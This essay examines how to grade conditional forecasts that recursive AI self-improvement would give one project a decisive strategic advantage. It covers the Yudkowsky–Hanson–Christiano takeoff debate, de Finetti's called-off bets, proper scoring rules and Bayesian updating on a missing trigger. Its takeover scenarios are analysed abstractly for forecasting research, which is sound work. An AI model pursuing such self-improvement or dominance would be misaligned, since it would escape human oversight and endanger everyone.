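# Refuted and untriggered premises: how to score conditional forecasts of a decisive AI lead

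## What was forecast, and why it is hard to grade

A decisive AI lead is a hypothetical situation in which one AI project gets so far ahead that no other can catch up with it or restrain it. Several writers have forecast such a lead, mainly because they expected AI to eventually take over the work of improving AI, with each gain speeding up the next. They call this process recursive self-improvement. The simplest form of the forecast is that if recursive self-improvement begins, one project will gain a decisive lead.

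A conditional forecast has the form "if A happens, B will follow," and the forecaster usually gives a probability for B given A. The event A is the trigger. The forecast is fairly simple to grade when the trigger occurs. When it does not occur, or when people cannot agree whether it has, the forecaster and the critic can both claim that the same uneventful record supports them.

### The two sides

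The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good compared machines with people and did not say which of several rival machines would win. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's passage and asked how much ability an AI gains in return for the effort it puts into improving itself.

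Yudkowsky argued in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, that an AI past a certain threshold would become enormously more capable while the rest of the world barely changed by comparison. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, republished the posts with the transcript of a live debate from 2011. There Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small team combines published science with some deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He wrote that his argument would hold as well for a takeoff of two years as for one of a week. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the forecast more systematic. He tied the size of the lead to how long the transition to superhuman AI takes, and he thought a slow transition improbable.

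Hanson doubted that a small team could outpace the rest of the world. He thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose group set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. In 1968 the group showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and thought somebody should work on it.

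Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took over the gradualist side. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out his case. Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it, and that the world will speed up in stages. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Since neither critic called the forecast impossible, a fair grade has to compare the probabilities people assigned. Several years without a fast takeoff would not by themselves prove one camp right.

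### Takeoff, decisive advantage and sudden jumps

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Christiano instead counted a takeoff as gradual if world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one, and he forecast that it would. A takeoff of several years would be moderate by Bostrom's definition and could still be gradual by Christiano's, so two people who expect the same events can disagree on whether to call the takeoff slow.

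Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let one project achieve complete world domination. In an online reading group on his book, where Katja Grace (2014) opened the discussion of this topic with *Superintelligence 7*, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. If the only nuclear power may not have had a decisive advantage, a company whose model tops the rankings for half a year is not close to having one.

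A discontinuity model is one in which AI's power jumps suddenly instead of growing through many useful intermediate stages. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, a post that divides the dispute over takeoff into four points of disagreement, treats discontinuity and the intelligence explosion as separate questions, though people often conflate them. Finding a single missing insight could make AI far more capable overnight without any self-improvement. Self-improvement could also proceed smoothly, as Christiano expects. He agrees that AI will help develop better AI and that growth will eventually run away, but he denies that either requires a jump. Evidence against sudden jumps therefore weakens versions of the forecast that depend on one much more than versions that don't.

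### Why a close race settles little by itself

In late 2026, several companies offer AI systems of similar strength, the best followers trail them by months, and no project has anything like a decisive strategic advantage. Critics may say the forecast of a decisive lead has failed, but proponents may answer that it hasn't failed yet because recursive self-improvement has not begun.

The proponent has a point, because a model that ends with a decisive lead can start with a close race. In Bostrom's example, an AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where its own efforts drive most of its improvement, and three more months to reach vast superiority. A project with a six-month head start then finishes three months before its rival reaches the point of self-driven improvement. For the first nine months, an observer would have seen two projects six months apart. Grace added that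 until an AI drives its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how a process can look stable until it crosses a threshold. In a pile of uranium and graphite, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by causing fissions. The neutron level settles when k is below 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of such a pile six inches at a time. After each step, the neutron level rose and then flattened out. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

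Fermi understood what neutrons do in uranium, and he calculated in advance that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers. Someone who had watched only the chart would have seen it level off repeatedly and might have expected it to do so again. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands the improvement of minds the way Fermi understood the pile, and he said he was not arguing by analogy. His concession matters because a flat chart alone is equally consistent with a pile that is about to go critical and one that never will.

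Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty when they looked for something to bet on. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden catastrophe. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that "these worlds look the same until you are dead." Three months after their debate, they found that they disagreed about how likely AI was to win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a certain date, with Yudkowsky giving somewhat higher odds. The blogger who reported the bet admitted that he had not worked out how it related to takeoff. Christiano's forecast about world output is exact, but it can be graded only if growth speeds up enormously, so this gradualist forecast also depends on a trigger.

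### Four verdicts

It is better to grade each premise separately than to give the whole forecast a single grade, because evidence can check some premises but not others. Each premise can receive one of four verdicts. A premise is borne out if evidence has shown it to be true. A refuted premise is a claim that is part of the model or that the model depends on, and that evidence has shown to be false, whether or not the trigger has occurred. An untriggered premise is a claim about what follows the trigger, which nobody can check directly until the trigger occurs. A premise is too vague to grade if its wording fits almost any outcome.

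Suppose an engineer forecasts that if a dam breaks, the village will flood within an hour. Years pass and the dam holds. The dry village doesn't count against the forecast, because the engineer never said the dam would break. Then surveyors map the valley and find that it drains away from the village. The forecast assumed that the water would run towards the village, so one of its premises has been refuted even though the dam never broke.

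The engineer's other claims may be graded differently. If he also said how much water the reservoir holds, and soundings confirm his figure, that claim is borne out, though it has little bearing on a village that lies upstream. If he said the wall would give way all at once rather than crumble, that claim is untriggered, because only a break could test it directly. If he also warned that the villagers would "pay for it one day", that claim can't be graded, because either a flood or a rise in the price of insurance would make it true.

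The survey does not prove that the village is safe, because a landslide might block the valley's outlet and send the water back. But anyone who still forecasts a flood now needs a new argument, and the dam's still standing is not one. People could find the error only by checking the slope of the ground, not by arguing about the dry houses.

The AI forecasts contain premises of all these kinds. In the live debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among their own members, because each team mostly wrote its own code and took little from the others. People can check this claim against what laboratories do, whether or not a takeoff happens. He also held that an AI past the threshold would improve rapidly until it came near the limits of its hardware. Nobody can test that directly until some AI crosses the threshold. Gradualists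 have made vague forecasts too. Christiano expected the world to get "pretty crazy" before superintelligence arrived, and Yudkowsky had to press him for a version concrete enough to disagree with.

Splitting the forecast up also shows where the two sides disagree. In Grace's reading group, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that there are several reasons to expect a decisive strategic advantage from very fast changes in AI's abilities, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. But he doubted that the changes would come so fast. "If self-improvement begins, one project pulls ahead" thus combines two claims, that self-improvement leads to very rapid change and that very rapid change leads to a decisive lead. A forecaster could be wrong about the first and still be right about the second.

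Grading the forecast depends on three questions. The first is how to score the conditional itself, the probability that a forecaster gave to a decisive lead once self-improvement begins, if no case has occurred to score it on. The second is how much the missing trigger counts against the model behind the forecast. The delay counts against a model that implied self-improvement by now, even if its conditional remains untested. The third is whether the trigger is in fact missing. Yudkowsky meant an AI that can strongly and sustainably improve itself. On the blogger's reading of Christiano, the self-improvement loop had already started with Codex, an early AI coding tool, because it made AI researchers a little faster. Laboratories now hand AI a growing share of their research, which falls somewhere between those two definitions.

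## Scoring a conditional forecast when the condition never occurs

A bet that "if A happens, B will follow" needs a rule for when A does not happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed that both sides then take their money back. He used this arrangement, known as a called-off bet, to define conditional probability, the probability of B given A, or P(B|A).

### De Finetti's called-off bet

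Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, found the idea in a typescript that de Finetti dated September 1928. De Finetti imagined a man who bets that a coin will show heads if he throws it, and who then doesn't throw it. The man cannot claim to have won. In a 1932 lecture course, de Finetti used the example of two people who bet on which team will win a football match and agree that a draw voids the bet. He said they are betting on the statement that if one of the teams wins, it will be a particular one. That statement is true or false if a team wins, and neither if the match is a draw.

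Suppose a bettor pays q euros for a contract on B given A. The contract pays 1 euro if A and B both happen and nothing if A happens without B. If A does not happen, the seller refunds the price. The bettor gains 1 − q in the first case, loses q in the second and breaks even in the third, so her expected gain is P(A and B) − q·P(A). The bet is fair when this is zero, so the fair price is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is the textbook formula for P(B|A).

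In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti derived the formula instead of assuming it. He started from the requirement that nobody should accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall, which philosophers now call a Dutch book. Suppose a man prices a 1-euro bet on A at 50 cents and a 1-euro bet on "A and B" at 30 cents. By the formula, his price for B given A should be 60 cents, but he names 80. An opponent sells him the called-off bet on B given A for 80 cents, buys the bet on "A and B" from him for 30, and sells him a bet on A that costs 40 cents and pays 80. The man then loses 10 cents whatever happens. If A and B both happen, he gains 20 cents on the first bet, loses 70 on the second and gains 40 on the third. If A happens without B, he loses 80, gains 30 and gains 40. If A does not happen, he gets his 80 cents back on the first bet, gains 30 on the second and loses 40 on the third.

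This result depends on the refund. *On the Dutch Book Method for Conditionals* (Snow Zhang, 2024) shows that different rules for settling bets on conditionals justify different probabilities. One example is a claim about a fair die that joins two conditionals with "or": if the result is prime, it will be 2, or if the result is not prime, it will be 1. A bookmaker could pay out only on a 1 or a 2, pay in full on a 1 or a 2 and a third of the stake on anything else, or pay in full every time. The fair prices are then 1/3, 5/9 and 1, and none of them exposes the bettor to a sure loss under its own rule. People who argue over the grade of a conditional forecast often haven't agreed on what happens if A fails.

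### The matching penalty

De Finetti came to distrust bets as a way of finding out what people believe. As Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, the opponent in his scheme chooses which side of each bet to take and how large to make it. Someone who names a price may therefore be guessing at the opponent's opinions instead of stating their own. De Finetti replaced the bet with a penalty that involves no opponent. If the forecaster reports q as the probability of B given A, the penalty is

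1_A(q − 1_B)²

where 1_A equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not, and 1_B does the same for B. Lower is better. A forecaster who reports 0.9 pays 0.01 if A happens and B follows, 0.81 if A happens and B does not, and nothing if A never happens. Without the 1_A in front, this is the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for forecasts of yes-or-no events.

The penalty and the bet lead to the same standard of consistency. According to *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2011), a set of conditional probabilities would expose its owner to a sure loss in betting exactly when some rival set can beat it on penalties.

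The penalty also rewards honesty. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of B given A is p, but reports q. If A happens, her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). If A does not happen, it is zero. Overall she expects to pay

P(A) × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Her report affects only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. So as long as P(A) is above zero, she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

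By the same formula, misreporting a belief by d adds P(A)·d² to the expected penalty, where P(A) is the forecaster's own probability for the trigger. If she believes 0.3 and reports 0.9, d is 0.6. This adds 0.36 to her expected penalty if she is sure A will happen, 0.072 if she gives A one chance in five, and 0.0036 if she gives it one chance in a hundred. If she thinks A is impossible, misreporting adds nothing. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (2014) that the consistency requirements also "place no restrictions" on the conditional forecast when the condition has probability zero. Someone who is certain that AI will never improve itself can therefore report any number for what would follow if it did.

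All of this assumes that the forecaster cannot influence A. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an early statement of this assumption from a 1956 paper by McCarthy, and notes that most later work on scoring rules relies on it. A forecaster who can influence A can sometimes expect a lower penalty if she misreports her beliefs. Suppose she believes B has an even chance of following A, and A has a probability of 0.8. If she reports 0.5, she expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. But if a report of 0.9 would alarm the government enough to cut the probability of A to 0.2, her expected penalty for that report is 0.2 × (0.16 + 0.25), or 0.082, less than half as much. She gains because a called-off forecast has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

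This difficulty matters for forecasts about AI because many of the people who make them are trying to change what laboratories do, and some work at the laboratories. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes. For predictions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that make the report with the best expected score as close to accurate as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for more than two outcomes. That includes a joint forecast of A and B, which has three outcomes: A does not happen, A happens with B, or A happens without B.

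### Two forecasters and a trigger that never comes

Let A be the start of recursive self-improvement by some agreed date, and let B be a decisive lead for one project. Forecaster X puts P(A) at 0.6 and P(B|A) at 0.9, while forecaster Y puts them at 0.2 and 0.3. The date passes, and A has not happened.

The called-off penalty is zero for both, so they tie. Two other common readings of "if A, then B" each give one forecaster a better score. One treats the forecast as the claim that A and B will both happen. X gave that claim a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, and Y gave it 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The claim turned out false, so their penalties are 0.54² and 0.06², and Y scores far better.

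The other reading is the material conditional of formal logic, which counts "if A, then B" as true in every case except A without B. X gave that exception a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, and therefore gave the material conditional 0.94. Y gave the exception 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, and the material conditional 0.86. Since A did not happen, the material conditional is true, and X scores better.

| Claim scored | X's probability | Y's probability | Status once A has failed | X's penalty | Y's penalty |
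|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B given A (called-off) | 0.90 | 0.30 | void | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.54 | 0.06 | false | 0.292 | 0.004 |
| Material conditional | 0.94 | 0.86 | true | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| A alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | false | 0.36 | 0.04 |

When A happens, all three readings of the conditional are true if B follows and false if it doesn't. They differ only when A fails. In his 1932 course, de Finetti described the material conditional as the statement that the called-off bet is "not false", so on that reading a void bet is a win. On the reading "A and B" it is a loss, and on de Finetti's own reading it is neither.

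Neither alternative measures how strongly someone believes that B would follow A, because a forecaster can get a low penalty by doubting A. A third forecaster might give A a probability of 0.05 and be certain that B would follow. He gives "A and B" a probability of 0.05, and his penalty is 0.0025. He beats the sceptical Y, although he believes in the conditional more firmly than X does. A fourth forecaster gives A a probability of 0.01 and is certain that B would not follow. She gives the material conditional a probability of 0.99, and her penalty is 0.0001. She beats X, although she rejects the conditional.

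Both mistakes turn up in arguments about AI. A critic who marks X down because no project has gained a decisive lead is scoring the forecast as if it were "A and B". A proponent who counts the forecast as a success because nothing has contradicted it is scoring it as a material conditional.

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table scores a forecast that X and Y actually made about A. X said the trigger would probably come by the date, and it did not, so Y deserves the better score. That score is only for predicting the trigger and doesn't show which of them was right about what would have followed. Whether X's worse score should also lower confidence in the model behind X's two numbers depends on how closely that model linked them.

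### Whether people treat such bets as void

In *Betting on conditionals* (2010), Politzer, Over and Baratgin tested whether people who aren't mathematicians accept de Finetti's rule. They recruited 178 people in a public library, all native French speakers who had finished secondary school, and randomly assigned them to six groups. Each participant saw a drawing of four square chips (three black, one white) and three round ones (two black, one white). Two groups read the sentence "If the chip is square then it is black," about a chip chosen at random. The other four read that Mary had bet Peter 1 euro on the same conditional and that Peter had accepted.

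Participants first gave either the chance that the sentence was true or the chance that Mary would win the bet. If they read the sentence as a conditional probability, the answer is 3/4, because three of the four square chips are black. If they read it as a conjunction, the answer is 3/7, the probability that a chip is both square and black. If they read it as a material conditional, the answer is 6/7, because only the one white square chip makes it false. Of those who read about the bet, 61% answered 3/4, 17% answered 3/7 and only 2% answered 6/7. For the plain sentence, the figures were 69%, 14% and 2%. Most of the remaining answers fitted none of the three readings.

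Some groups then had to suppose that the chip was round. When the researchers offered "the bet is called off" as an option alongside winning and losing, 79% of participants chose it for both a black and a white round chip. When they offered only winning and losing, 27% rejected the choice and said that there was no bet. Another 40% said both times that Mary had lost, 13% said both times that she had won, and 20% switched between the two. With the plain sentence, 52% chose "neither true nor false" when it was an option, and 13% volunteered it when it was not. A repeat with 234 psychology students gave the same pattern.

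So most people accept de Finetti's rule for a small, explicit bet, at least when someone reminds them that it is an option. The forced choice may be a better guide to public arguments, where a forecaster can usually be only right or wrong. When forced to choose, people were three times as likely to call the void bet a loss as a win. Politzer and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the odds favoured Mary, who could expect to gain 29 cents, so she lost a good opportunity when the bet was void. If people judge forecasts in the same way, someone like X will tend to get a bad reputation when the trigger never occurs, even if nobody has shown that the conditional was wrong.

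The experiment does not test the harder part of the AI case, because its participants could see every chip and knew for certain whether the drawn one was square. Even so, small changes confused them. One group was asked how likely Mary was to win if the chip was black. If void cases are ignored, only black squares remain and she is certain to win, but nobody gave that answer. More than half said 3/5, the share of black chips that are square.

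### How markets and forecasting platforms annul

A conditional prediction market makes the called-off bet a tradable contract. If A fails, the market cancels the trades and refunds buyers, so the price serves as an estimate of P(B|A). According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the takeoff debate, introduced the term "decision markets" for using such forecasts to choose between policies. The organiser opens a conditional market for each option, uses the prices to choose one, and cancels the trades on all the others.

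Traders in such a market can influence A, because their prices help to decide which option the organiser adopts. Someone who holds a profitable position on one option has a reason to understate the forecasts for the others, because trades on options that aren't adopted never count. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organiser always adopts the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee honest reports. The known remedy is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance, and to scale up the payments on unlikely options to match. If an option has one chance in a hundred, multiplying its penalties by a hundred restores the expected penalty of d² for a misreport of d. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small chances produce wildly variable rewards and very large possible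 losses for the organiser. The remedy isn't available for recursive self-improvement, because no lottery with known odds decides whether it begins, and without those odds nobody knows what to multiply by.

Conditional markets also work poorly when the trigger is improbable. A trader who pays 60 cents for a contract she thinks is worth 90 expects to make 30 cents if A happens. If A has one chance in fifty, her expected profit falls to 0.6 cents, and her money is tied up until the market closes.

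Metaculus, a forecasting platform that keeps scores rather than taking bets, annuls in the same way. Its conditional pairs, launched in February 2023, link a "parent" question about whether A will happen to a "child" question about B. Forecasters give one probability for B if the parent resolves as yes and another if it resolves as no. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025, depending on whether Microsoft's Bing had at least 5% of the search engine market by March 2024. The community put the probability of the fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not. If Bing fell short, Metaculus would score only the second forecast and annul the first.

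Pairing a forecast that assumes self-improvement with one that assumes its absence means that one of the two can always be scored. Someone who expects a decisive lead mainly because of self-improvement should give it a low probability without self-improvement, and that second forecast can be scored if self-improvement never occurs. But the score doesn't test the claim about what self-improvement would do. Two forecasters could both say that a decisive lead is very unlikely without self-improvement, earn the same good score, and still disagree completely about its effects.

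Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed, and resolves it as ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain. Forecasters get no score in either case. If they could not agree whether recursive self-improvement had begun, their conditional forecasts might go unscored even though no one had established that it hadn't.

A condition without a deadline causes a worse problem. Metaculus resolves a conditional only after resolving both the parent question (the condition) and the child question (the outcome), and it asks question writers to include explicit dates. If the parent is simply "AI will begin to improve itself", it can resolve yes but never no. Until AI begins to improve itself, the conditional stays open, bettors don't get their stakes back, and nobody can penalise a forecaster for having thought the condition likely.

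Adding a date solves this but narrows the forecast. "A by 2030" can fail, and a forecaster who also gives probabilities for 2028 and 2035 will collect several scores on the trigger. But B given "A by 2030" is a narrower claim than B given A. A trigger in 2029 might meet fewer well-funded rivals than one in 2040, so annulling the earlier conditional leaves the later one unchanged. B also needs a time limit, preferably one that runs from the trigger. Metaculus offered one candidate question on whether China and the United States would be at war by 2035 if China's GDP passed that of the United States by 2030. With that fixed end date, war would have had about eleven years to break out if China had overtaken in 2024, but would have only five if China overtakes at the end of 2029.

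### Bold claims at no risk

One objection to voiding is that it lets a forecaster make bold claims at no risk. Suppose he predicts that self-improvement would almost certainly give one project a decisive lead. His forecast goes unscored if self-improvement never begins, but he gets credit for foresight if it begins and he is right. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a general form of this incentive, in which people who know that others will check their forecasts only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate its probability.

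*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how badly such checking can go wrong. The researchers drew 10,000 random numbers, each from a bell curve with its own centre, and compared three ways of predicting them. The best method predicted the centre of each curve. Another always predicted zero, the overall average. An "extremist" method predicted the centre of each curve plus 2.5. Over all the draws, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best method. When the researchers kept only draws above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

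Called-off scoring avoids this mistake, although it looks similar. In the simulation, the same number decided whether a forecast counted and how good it was. The equivalent here would be to score X's probability for A only if A happens, in which case the best report is always 1. A called-off score uses A to decide whether the forecast counts and B to judge it. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, proved that a proper score remains proper under this kind of restriction, provided one first rescales the forecast to the chosen cases. For a forecast about A and B, this gives P(B|A). The bold forecaster therefore does run a risk, the P(A)·d² worked out above, which is substantial for a likely trigger and negligible for a remote one. If the attention he gets for an alarming number matters more to him than that risk, he will exaggerate.

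As the objection says, the called-off score ignores the probability the forecaster gives A. Holzmann and Klar call such a score "insensitive" to that probability, and they proved that adding a separate proper score for A, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, removes the insensitivity. This is the formal basis for the reply that a forecaster who wants credit for P(B|A) must also record P(A).

The reply works better against alarming forecasts than against dishonest ones. To claim that a decisive lead is 54% likely to come about through self-improvement, as X did, a forecaster must give self-improvement itself a probability of at least 54%. If it then fails to begin by the date, he loses at least 0.29 on the score for A. He can avoid that loss only by giving A a low probability, which limits the probability he can give to a decisive lead through self-improvement. But someone who honestly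 puts A at 2% and dishonestly puts B given A at 99% still loses almost nothing if A does not occur, because the extra score does not test his conditional probability. Readers should give such a number little weight unless he has a good record on other conditionals whose triggers did occur.

There is also no single correct way to add the two scores. Suppose A had happened and B had not followed. X would have scored 0.16 for A and 0.81 for B given A, a total of 0.97. Y would have scored 0.64 and 0.09, and would have won with the lower total of 0.73. If the judges had counted the score on A twice, X would have won by 1.13 to 1.37. Both totals are proper, meaning that they reward honest forecasts, so propriety is no reason to choose one over the other. It is safer to publish the two scores side by side, because their users want different things. A government preparing for the day self-improvement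 begins needs people who are good at predicting what comes next, even if their dates for the trigger have been poor.

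## What a missing trigger says about the model behind the forecast

If the trigger never occurs, a called-off score leaves the conditional forecast ungraded, but the wait can still make the model behind the forecast less credible. The amount of credibility lost depends partly on how soon the model implied that self-improvement would begin.

### Trigger rates

Suppose a model gives the trigger a constant rate of λ per year. The probability that t years pass without a trigger is then

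P(no trigger by t) = e^(−λt),

where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 10% a year, the probability of a quiet decade is 0.37, and the probability of eighteen quiet years is 0.165. At 2% a year, the figures are 0.82 and 0.698.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking two models equally likely. In this illustration, Model 1 has a trigger rate of 10% a year and a 0.9 probability of a decisive lead once the trigger occurs. Model 2 has a rate of 2% and a conditional probability of 0.3. Eighteen years then pass without a trigger, roughly the time from Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange in 2008 to late 2026, assuming self-improvement has not yet begun. This outcome is about 4.2 times as probable under Model 2 as under Model 1. The observer should multiply the odds of Model 2 against Model 1 by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, which lowers the probability of Model 1 from 50% to 19%.

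If the trigger comes within the next year, its arrival will be evidence for the model that made it likelier, so the observer should update the models' weights before averaging their forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3. At the outset, a trigger in the first year has a probability of 9.5% under Model 1 and 2.0% under Model 2. Its arrival would raise the probability of Model 1 from 50% to 83%, so the combined forecast of a decisive lead would be 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.3, or 0.80. After eighteen years without a trigger, one in the nineteenth would raise the probability of Model 1 from 19% to 53%, and the combined forecast would be 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.3, or 0.62.

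The forecast has dropped by 18 percentage points, although nobody has observed what follows a trigger. The models' conditional probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.3, and only the observer's confidence in each model has changed. A critic who rejected Model 1 after the long wait would quickly have to take it seriously again if the trigger came, because the evidence from one trigger would slightly outweigh the evidence from eighteen years without one.

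If the trigger has the same rate under both models, eighteen years without it are equally probable under each. The Bayes factor is then 1, and the combined forecast stays at 0.60, as it would after eighty such years.

The wait can even raise the probability of a decisive lead. Suppose the high-rate model is a gradualist one, in which AI soon starts to improve itself but the benefits spread widely, while the low-rate model involves a rare breakthrough that leaves everyone else behind. Years without the trigger are then evidence against the gradualist model, and the forecast of a decisive lead rises from 0.40 to 0.58.

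| Model 1: yearly rate, P(lead given trigger) | Model 2: yearly rate, P(lead given trigger) | Bayes factor for Model 2 after 18 quiet years | Forecast of a lead if the trigger comes in year 1 | Forecast if it comes in year 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0.9 | 2%, 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 10%, 0.9 | 2%, 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 20%, 0.9 | 2%, 0.3 | 25.5 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 10%, 0.9 | 10%, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
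| 10%, 0.3 | 2%, 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

A missing trigger counts against the conditional only through assumptions that the conditional shares with the forecast of the trigger. If each possible model has a trigger rate λ and a conditional probability q that does not depend on the date, then after t years without a trigger, the observer multiplies each model's probability by e^(−λt) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The multiplier does not depend on q, so if λ and q were independent in the observer's initial probabilities, the wait leaves the probabilities of the different values of q unchanged.

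### Counting the quiet years

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2021) published a similar calculation for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. It worked out what someone should have believed about AGI's arrival in 2021 if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and that AGI had not yet arrived. The calculation deliberately left out what people knew about AI's progress, so its results are not a current forecast.

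One traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in N trials a probability of 1/(N + 2) on the next. If each year is a trial, 64 failures leave a probability of 1 in 66 for the following year and 20% for the period to 2036. But the same rule gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the first year of research. Open Philanthropy considered that far too high and preferred around 1 in 300. With that starting point, the 64 failures lower the yearly probability only to 1 in 364, which gives about 4% by 2036.

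The same 64 years thus reduce one forecaster's yearly probability by a factor of 33 and the other's by less than a fifth. A long absence most reduces the forecasts of people who expected the event almost at once. Open Philanthropy also combined several rival rules, then reduced the weight of those under which so long a wait was improbable. It estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and concluded that the failure to develop AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arriving by then. It argued that anyone with an estimate much below 5% would need to have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

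Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for counting trials. When Open Philanthropy instead counted increases in the computing power used for AI as trials, its central estimate rose from 4% to 15%, because it expected computing power to grow so fast that many trials would fall in the next few years. Similarly, if the chance of self-improvement depends on computing power, most of the evidence from an eighteen-year wait comes from its last few years.

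A long wait without the trigger may not count against a model with a threshold. Suppose Model 1 had implied a rate of zero for the first fifteen years, while computers were too weak, and 10% a year after that. The probability of eighteen years without the trigger would then be 0.74, slightly higher than the 0.70 under Model 2, so the wait would slightly favour Model 1. Fermi's uranium pile had such a threshold, which he had calculated beforehand. A forecaster who names a threshold only after the wait cannot claim the same credit, because he could have chosen one to fit a wait of any length.

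### Which premise failed

If a model's forecast put the trigger too early, something in the model is wrong, but the error may lie in a premise that has no bearing on what follows the trigger. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem. Physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because they also need assumptions about their instruments, the surroundings and other theories. When a prediction fails, they learn only that at least one member of the group is wrong, and, in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed." The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem.

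The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of Duhem's examples. Newton's followers held that light consists of particles and inferred that it travels faster in water than in air. The physicist Foucault found the reverse. Duhem argued that this result refuted their system as a whole, but not necessarily the claim that light consists of particles. He thought physicists could have built a different particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to.

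Defending a theory in this way sometimes works. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. No such planet existed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the orbit. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists often treat protecting a theory with extra assumptions as a flaw in human reasoning, although Neptune's discovery shows that it can be productive.

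Early forecasts of self-improving AI leave the same kind of choice. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's record, he apparently believed in 2001 that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010." Perhaps the team failed because its ideas were wrong, because it had too little money, or because the task needed far more computing power than anyone had at the time. If the team lacked money, we would learn nothing from its failure about what a self-improving AI would do. We might learn a good deal if the task needed enormous computing power, because that would limit who could build such an AI.

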